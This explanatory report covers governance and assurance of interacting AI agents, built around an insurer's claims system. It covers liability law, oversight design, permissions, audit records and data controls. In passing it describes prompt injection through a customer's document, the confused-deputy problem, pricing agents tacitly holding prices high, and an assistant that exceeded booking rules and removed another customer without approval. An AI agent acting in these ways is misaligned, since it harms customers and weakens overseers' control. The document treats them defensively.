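Because current tests can prove little, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible" and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the insurer's system, which handles customers' bank details. But much of the guidance explains how to control agents with sensitive access, so the advice makes more sense as a starting point that an operator should move beyond only as its evidence improves.

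### Standards still in development

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards that could make such evidence easier to compare. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A NIST concept paper from August 2025 proposed separate sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but buyers often write such standards into contracts.

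A shared way to identify agents would help establish who sent a message and with what authority, but it would not show that the message was accurate or that two properly identified agents would work safely together.

Military researchers face a similar problem with swarms, groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set out assurance priorities for swarms in 2026. A swarm has to be assessed as a group, because one vehicle's movement changes what the others do. Swarms are therefore a useful precedent for testing several machines together, but a weaker one for assigning responsibility, since one armed force usually buys and commands the whole swarm. In that respect, a swarm is more like the insurer's own three agents than an exchange between the insurer and a repair firm.

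### Who answers for an interaction between organisations

Suppose the insurer's agent asks a repair firm's agent to arrange a repair of a customer's fridge, and the two agree on a price, a date and the customer's share of the cost. Each company can show that it tested its own agent, but none of the instruments in the table clearly requires either company to test the two agents together, keep a common record of the exchange or be able to stop both agents. Some critics conclude that no one is responsible for interactions between organisations.

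General law already assigns responsibility for much of what could go wrong when AI agents interact. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An insurer in one of those states could not avoid paying a repair bill its agent had agreed to simply because no employee had seen it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

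If the insurer's agent told the repair firm's agent that the customer kept insulin in the fridge, the insurer would be responsible under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for the decision to share health data, even if it had delegated that decision to software. Two companies that jointly decide how to use personal data must agree on their respective responsibilities, and anyone harmed can claim against either company.

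The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A supplier may therefore be liable for a failure that appears only when two agents interact. People can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being overcharged.

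Competition law has a larger gap. It prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, and sellers who pass confidential data through the same pricing software may break that rule. But it generally doesn't prohibit sellers from independently observing and matching each other's prices. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments kept prices high this way, without exchanging messages. Customers could therefore pay too much without any company making an unlawful agreement.

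An Australian case shows how responsibility can be unclear even when the harm is obvious. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing an ABC News report, describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had not explicitly approved this. The customer who lost the place had no contract with the user or the assistant's developer. That customer could complain to the gym, but the gym might blame its booking software, the user or the developer, and the loss was too small to justify a lawsuit.

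Legal liability gives companies little incentive to prevent harm that nobody detects. If a flaw in how two companies' agents negotiate cost each of 100,000 customers A$2, the total loss would be A$200,000, but few customers would notice and none would have much reason to sue. In Anthropic's experimental market, people with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger one did.

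Another obstacle is proving what happened. The five countries' agencies describe a payment error caused by the decisions of several AI agents, where scattered logs make it hard to explain the error or assign responsibility. This problem arises even inside one organisation. When two companies are involved, each may hold half of the record and have a reason to keep it private. Courts can order disclosure, but only after someone has brought a case, and only if the companies kept the records.

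The criticism is therefore stronger when applied to assurance before harm than to liability afterwards. Existing law can often hold someone liable for a wrong price, a leaked medical detail or a damaged fridge, but it seldom requires anyone to show in advance that agents from different organisations work safely together. The insurer and the repair firm could provide much of that assurance through a contract for joint tests and shared records. A customer's personal agent is harder to include because it may arrive through the insurer's public web form, without anyone having agreed a test with its owner or developer.

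## Building responsibility into agent interaction and generated data from the start

The law seldom makes companies show in advance that linked agents are safe, so an insurer that wants such evidence has to plan for it. Some of the evidence is impossible to collect later. If nobody logged which agent changed a customer's file, an investigator can't reconstruct the change after a wrong payment. Staff may also be unable to tell agents' notes from verified records when the company trains its next model if both have sat in the same folder for a year.

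Armed forces face a harder version of this problem. In 2023, the Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) explains what it takes to build ethical and legal compliance into a system, and into the institutions that use it, from the start. Someone must actively design for the outcomes it recommends.

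### Duties at each stage of a system's life

GC REAIM uses nine stages from a framework by the standards association of the IEEE, an engineering body. The table condenses them into six and adds a possible counterpart at the insurer.

| Stage | Requirement | Counterpart at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | State the purpose, limits and trade-offs, and plan how to meet the laws that apply | Decide which losses agents may settle, and whether the task needs agents at all |
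| Research and development | Check data quality, review legality, test, and record key design decisions | Fix the handoff formats and decide who can write to which file |
| Procurement | Confirm that the system and its data meet the buyer's needs | Make the supplier announce model updates in advance |
| Testing and training | Test against the intended use, and train operators and leaders in the system's limits | Test the assembled system, and show reviewers its typical mistakes |
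| Use | Watch for drift, report incidents, and retest after significant updates | Sample settled claims every month |
| Review and retirement | Decide whether to reuse, change or withdraw the system, and dispose of its data | Close the agents' accounts, and decide which logs to keep |

Responsibility should be built in early because the people who discover a flaw during use often can't fix it. A claims reviewer can reject a payment that ignores the excess, but can't rewrite the two agents' mismatched instructions, which caused the error. Early plans should also cover how to retire an agent, because one with its own account and storage may outlast the project that created it.

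Beyond the system itself, GC REAIM calls for a map of who is responsible for what at each stage, training that counters over-reliance on AI, and a secure way for operators to report misuse or malfunctions. These measures matter as much as the software, because a stop button does little good if reviewers are blamed for the delay when they press it.

### From armed forces to insurers

Little in the table is specific to war, and GC REAIM took some of its models from civilian government. One is Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, which gives a government system one of four impact ratings, bases the safeguards on that rating and requires officials to publish the result.

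The framework applies less well where it relies on military organisation. An armed force trains the people who operate its systems and can order them to follow a procedure. The insurer can train its own reviewers, but it has no such authority over its customers or a repair firm's staff, let alone their agents. None of GC REAIM's three guiding principles deals with systems that belong to different owners. Military documentation also often has to stay classified, whereas a repair firm could reasonably ask to see the insurer's test results before connecting its agent.

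GC REAIM also wants humans to keep ultimate responsibility for every critical decision, which in war can include a decision to kill. If the insurer treated each A$250 payment as critical, its reviewers would focus on small mistakes it can correct. The insurer would do better to reserve their time for decisions such as accusing a customer of fraud.

Military commanders can be liable for crimes by the people under them. This doctrine rests on one human's authority over another, and GC REAIM warns against applying it to the relationship between a human and a machine. A company makes a similar mistake if it calls a coordinating agent a "supervisor" and lets it take a manager's place in the chain of responsibility, because nobody can discipline or sue the agent.

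### When "by design" is only a slogan

A company can adopt the phrase "responsible by design", publish a set of principles and appoint a committee without changing any software. Many of GC REAIM's recommendations use words such as "ensure" and "as appropriate", which an auditor can't test. GC REAIM also concedes that including legal considerations in the design doesn't guarantee that a system will operate accurately. At worst, adopting the phrase could produce the kind of "paper safety" that the Nimrod had.

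An auditor could start by checking when the design changed and why. If responsibility shaped the design, the company should be able to name a feature that it changed or dropped before launch because of a legal or safety concern. If every review approved the original plan, the reviews probably came too late or the reviewers had no power to change it.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a more systematic check. They describe a gap between the rules an organisation sets for its agents and the points in the system where something can block an action or later prove what happened. To close it, they ask four questions about each rule:

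1. Can the system observe the event before or as it happens?
2. Is the rule exact enough for software to apply?
3. Is there time to intervene without defeating the task?
4. Could someone reconstruct afterwards whether the rule held?

If the first three answers are yes, software can enforce the rule before the action takes effect. If any of them is no but the fourth is yes, an audit should check the rule. Other rules need a decision at the design stage or human judgement. The insurer's rules would be spread across all four groups.

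| Rule | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than A$500 | Software, before the payment | The amount is visible and the limit is exact |
| Pay the wrong amount in at most one claim in 500 | Audit of a sample | Nobody can confirm the right amount without settling the claim again |
| Use checkers with different blind spots from the assessment agent | Design | A single payment gives no sign of a shared blind spot |
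| Treat customers fairly | Human judgement, with periodic audits | People disagree about what fairness requires |

A rule in the wrong place can do harm. Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a purchasing agent, where software blocks every supplier outside the approved catalogue, including one the company legitimately needs in an emergency. In another example, the agent pauses for human approval as it should, but the log doesn't record who approved the purchase or what information they had, so even if the purchase was fine, nobody can show that it was.

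They therefore propose a minimum record for every action that changes something outside the system. For one of the insurer's payments, it would contain:

- the agent's identity and whose authority it used
- the rule that applied and the verdict
- the state of the claim file at that moment
- the exact amount and account
- any human approval or exception
- the bank's transaction number
- a link to the full log

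An auditor can measure part of "responsible by design" by picking 50 payments at random and counting how many have all seven.

The four questions are still an unproven worksheet. Koch and Wellbrock derived them from 24 sources without running experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether different people would sort the same rules in the same way. They cite some evidence for intervening before an action takes effect. In one study, checking each step in advance cut an agent's harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average, leaving about a third of them.

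### Attribution and authorisation

The Australian framework applies the same approach to linked agents. Reid and colleagues focus on four governance practices that such agents make harder. Attribution means finding out who or what caused an outcome, and authorisation means making sure each agent acts with somebody's permission. Oversight lets people see what agents are doing and intervene, and evaluation determines whether the system is fit for purpose.

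Even with complete logs, an investigator may know which agent sent a wrong payment but not who is responsible for it, because several agents used one shared account. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a lasting identity that links it to a named owner. The identity should distinguish running copies of the same agent, since five copies of the assessment agent may have received different information. Some failures have no single faulty step. When two agents treat the excess differently, the fault lies in the connection between them, so someone has to own that connection as well as the agents.

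When two companies are involved, each can sign its own part of the log with a cryptographic key, so that later changes are detectable. The signature also commits the company to its version of events, which would help the insurer and the repair firm if they disagreed about a price. As Reid and colleagues point out, though, it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

The main authorisation measure is to narrow permissions at each delegation. For example, a claims manager with authority over every food-spoilage claim might give the coordinating agent authority over only today's claims. The assessment agent could only read one customer's policy, and the payment agent could send one payment, to the account on file, within the next hour. If a hidden instruction in a customer's document misled the assessment agent, it would still have no permission to move money.

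An agent without permission to make a payment could still persuade the payment agent to make it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Language models are prone to it because their training seldom teaches them to question the authority behind a request. The payment agent's software therefore needs to check the original permission at the moment of payment, whatever the other agent has written.

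An agent should also check its permissions again just before it makes a commitment. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller then has a commitment that the buyer can't cancel alone. Permissions should also end when the work does. If an operator shuts down a coordinating agent, the agents it started may keep running unless the shutdown reaches them or their own time limits expire.

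### Oversight and evaluation

Human review works only while reviewers have time to think. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per claim and can handle 210 in a seven-hour day. If a storm brings 4,200 claims in one day, the insurer needs 20 reviewers. If it has only five, they can spend just 30 seconds on each claim. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less urgent work or bring in more people. The insurer would therefore have to accept a queue after a storm, when fast payment is most attractive.

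An operator can check whether the limit is right by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the reviewers' queue and measuring how many they catch. Software has to remove the seeded errors before any claims are paid. If the agents get one claim in 100 wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, one claim in 500 leads to a wrong payment. If reviewers rush and catch only 40 per cent, three in 500 do. The sample of seeded errors has to be reasonably large, because catching 40 of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 66 to 90 per cent.

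Mistakes that staff invent may be easier to spot than those that agents make, so Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers on past cases too. Experts first judge these cases with ample time, and the company then measures how many of the problems they found are also caught by reviewers working at normal speed. Reid and colleagues also advise leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to check the agents.

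Evaluation means staged tests of the assembled system, and structured handoffs make those tests more informative. With a fixed record, testers can corrupt a value, count rejected messages or check whether an amount is within a plausible range. Reid and colleagues add a final check that compares the output with the customer's original request, because the system can settle the wrong loss even when every agent completes its own part.

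The insurer can't put a repair firm's agent through the same tests without the firm's help. It can build stand-ins, but these test its agent only against counterparts its engineers imagined. Copies of its own agent would be the easiest stand-ins to build and probably the least useful, since they would interpret an ambiguous message the same way. Reid and colleagues consider a shared test environment more valid, with results open to every participant. The insurer can't secure the firm's participation through technology, but it can make joint testing a contractual condition of connecting.

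### Controls on generated data

The claims settled without an agent's help maintain people's skills and also give the insurer data that no model has influenced. To keep that second advantage, the insurer has to know which of its data a model has influenced.

Reid and colleagues recommend marking the origin of shared files, separating generated material from verified material, and instructing agents to give verified material more weight. Each field should have its own origin label, because a single closed claim can contain a customer's words, an agent's summary and an amount that staff corrected. The labels should also stay with the data when someone copies it, which a note in a file name won't reliably do.

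Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. On Moltbook, advice to agents had no visible effect until it became a step in their checklist. The insurer could instead keep verified records in a store that agents can read but not write to. An agent's note would stay in a separate area until a person or program checked it against an outside source, such as the electricity company's record of the power cut. Payment software would accept only verified fields.

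The label for generated data also needs to identify the model that produced it. The owl experiment shows why a name alone isn't enough, so the insurer should also record the model's version, its instructions, any fine-tuning and the base model. If the insurer plans to train a model with the same base, the risk of subliminal learning is a reason to generate the data with an unrelated model.

Privacy checks are easier if personal details never enter the data. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which agents work with placeholders for names, dates of birth and account numbers, and separate software inserts the real values only for recipients with permission to see them. The agents' logs then contain placeholders too, which makes them safer to reuse. A free-text note about a customer in a small town who lost a particular medicine on a particular night may still identify the person without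 a name. Before reusing logs or generated claims, the insurer should search them for such details and for close matches to real files.

Keeping real data protects against both model collapse and false confidence. Suppose the insurer receives 60,000 food-spoilage claims a year, and staff work out the correct payment for a random tenth of them without seeing the agents' answer. Half of these 6,000 claims could go into training, and the other half could be held out for testing. This takes staff time on claims that agents could have settled, and privacy law may limit how long the company can keep the files.

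All of this should lead to a release decision before anyone uses generated data. A named person, preferably outside the team that produced the batch, would decide separately whether it can be used for training and for testing, because the risks differ. A batch of unusual fraud attempts might be excellent for finding failures but would distort an error rate. Before approving a batch for training, they could ask for a small trial that compares training on the generated claims with training on the same number of real ones.

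Even a careful release decision can miss a trait that no filter detects, so the insurer also needs to record which models learned from which batch. GC REAIM similarly calls for audit trails to include training and validation datasets. If a batch later proves faulty, the insurer can find and replace every affected agent, much as a carmaker recalls vehicles with a faulty part.

### A short assurance case for the claims system

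These measures produce the evidence for an assurance case. The insurer's top claim is that for twelve months, on food-spoilage claims under A$500 that customers file themselves through its web form, the system will pay the wrong amount in no more than one claim in 500. Three sub-claims support it:

1. **Performance:** the assembled system, including its reviewers, stays within that limit on claims like those in the test.
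2. **Control:** throughout the year, only the tested system settles claims automatically, and only claims of the tested kind.
3. **Data:** the test claims resemble the ones customers will file, and the payments listed as correct are correct.

The top claim follows if the system meets the limit on a certain kind of claim, doesn't change, and receives only that kind. Without the data claim, the test result would not be evidence about real customers.

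| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3,000 past claims run through agents and reviewers, with at most one wrong payment | A second wrong payment among the 3,000 | A new model version, prompt, tool or handoff format |
| Control | Software that blocks untested versions and sends other claims to staff; permission logs; limits on reviewer load; results of seeded errors | A customer's agent that filed claims without anyone noticing | A new agent with access to customer files, or an extension to flood damage |
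| Data | Random selection; payments that staff worked out without seeing the agents' answers; labels that exclude generated claims; a comparison with recent claims | "Correct" payments that someone copied from an agent's earlier decisions | New policy wording, a different mix of customers, or a new batch of training data |

The first row follows from the statistics of rare errors. If one payment in 3,000 claims is wrong, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is 0.16 per cent. If two are wrong, it is 0.21 per cent, just above the 0.2 per cent limit. The insurer can use invented claims to look for weaknesses, but it can't count them among the 3,000.

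The control claim is the weakest of the three, because an agent can fill in a web form much as a person would. The insurer can't be sure of noticing when this happens, so it needs a way to detect the consequences. It can use the tenth of all claims that staff settle, which comes to 500 a month. Suppose the company suspends automatic payment and reopens the case whenever it finds four or more wrong payments in a month's sample. If the true error rate is one in 500, this happens by chance in about 2 per cent of months. If the rate has risen to one in 100, the rule has about a 73 per cent chance of being triggered in the first month. A rise to two in 500 would trigger it in only 14 per cent of months, so a small increase in errors could go undetected for half a year.

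The payment limit keeps the losses from such a delay affordable. At one error in 100, the system makes about 50 wrong payments a month, which total at most A$25,000 if software also blocks second payments on the same claim. The case is easier to defend for a claim of A$500 for a fridge of food than for a house fire, with the same agents and the same error rate.

### Where to put the effort

There are three main views on what companies should prioritize: keeping agents narrow in scope, assuring whole systems continuously, or improving the environment in which agents interact.

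Narrow agents have the best record so far, in that companies already use them with customers. Reid and colleagues recommend few tools, tight goals and written procedures for organisations that deal with unknown agents but don't want to rely on trusting them. The strongest argument for this approach is that a limit in ordinary software holds even if every test of the model was wrong. The drawback is that narrow agents can't do some work, including the unusual requests for which a flexible agent would be most useful. Critics can also object that agents can be dangerous in combination even if each one is narrow, as with the agent that reads bank details and the one that sends emails.

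In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue for continuous assurance because annual audits can't keep up with agents that may exist for only seconds. They borrow the idea of "posture" from cybersecurity, where software constantly checks whether safeguards are working. Their method breaks a claim into objectives and connects each objective to a source of evidence and a threshold. Software tests the evidence and returns a pass or a fail. The results combine into an assessment of a system, then of an organisation, and eventually of a whole industry.

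This approach is most useful when something changes between audits. If a supplier replaced the insurer's model, a continuous check could fail the same day, while a yearly certificate would remain in place. But every objective needs data that software can read and a person who responds to failures. Running many checks also produces frequent false alarms. If 100 independent daily checks each had a 1 per cent chance of failing wrongly, at least one would do so on about 63 per cent of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

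The main objection is that a company-wide score that adds up separate passes invites readers to infer a safe whole from safe parts, an inference Spera's theorem rules out. The score would miss a leak through a shared folder unless somebody had written a claim about the folder. The evidence for the method is also thin. Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing audit frameworks and found none ready for continuous assurance, then rated their own framework as ready on a scale they had designed. Their worked example applies Australian government guidance to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. It shows that someone can carry out the method, but not that the method prevents failures.

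Supporters of the third view would put more effort into identity, reputation and enforcement in the places where agents meet. Only this approach reaches agents that the insurer doesn't own. Parts of it already exist. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets customers of two banks authorise an agent to buy things and shows the shop and the banks that an agent made the purchase. MIT's Project NANDA is developing a registry that would list agents along with signals such as accuracy and number of incidents. For enforcement, a marketplace could delay transactions or suspend agents whose prices move together suspiciously.

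The difficulty is mostly coordination. No single company can build this infrastructure, each benefits if others pay for it, and in open environments nobody has the authority to issue identities or order an agent to stop. Reputation is also easy to fake as long as new identities are easy to create. If a repair firm's agent has seven good ratings out of ten, its owner could register 100 new agents, have each leave a good rating, and raise the score from 70 to 97 per cent. Agents may also build the infrastructure themselves. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on the public servers that supply agents with tools, which found that the share of servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 to 62 per cent in about a year.

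The three approaches protect against different things, but an insurer with a limited budget has to choose which to adopt first. Limits should come first, because they are cheap and work even if nobody notices a problem. Continuous checks come next, starting with the monthly sample and the connections between agents rather than a company-wide score. The insurer can also open a separate entrance for customers' agents, with a login, terms of use and a fixed record to fill in, even though it can't create an identity system for the whole internet. Agents that use this entrance would move from the open setting to the federated one, where the insurer can test them and suspend their access. Some owners will still send their agents through the public form, so the insurer would have to make the new entrance faster or easier than pretending to be human.
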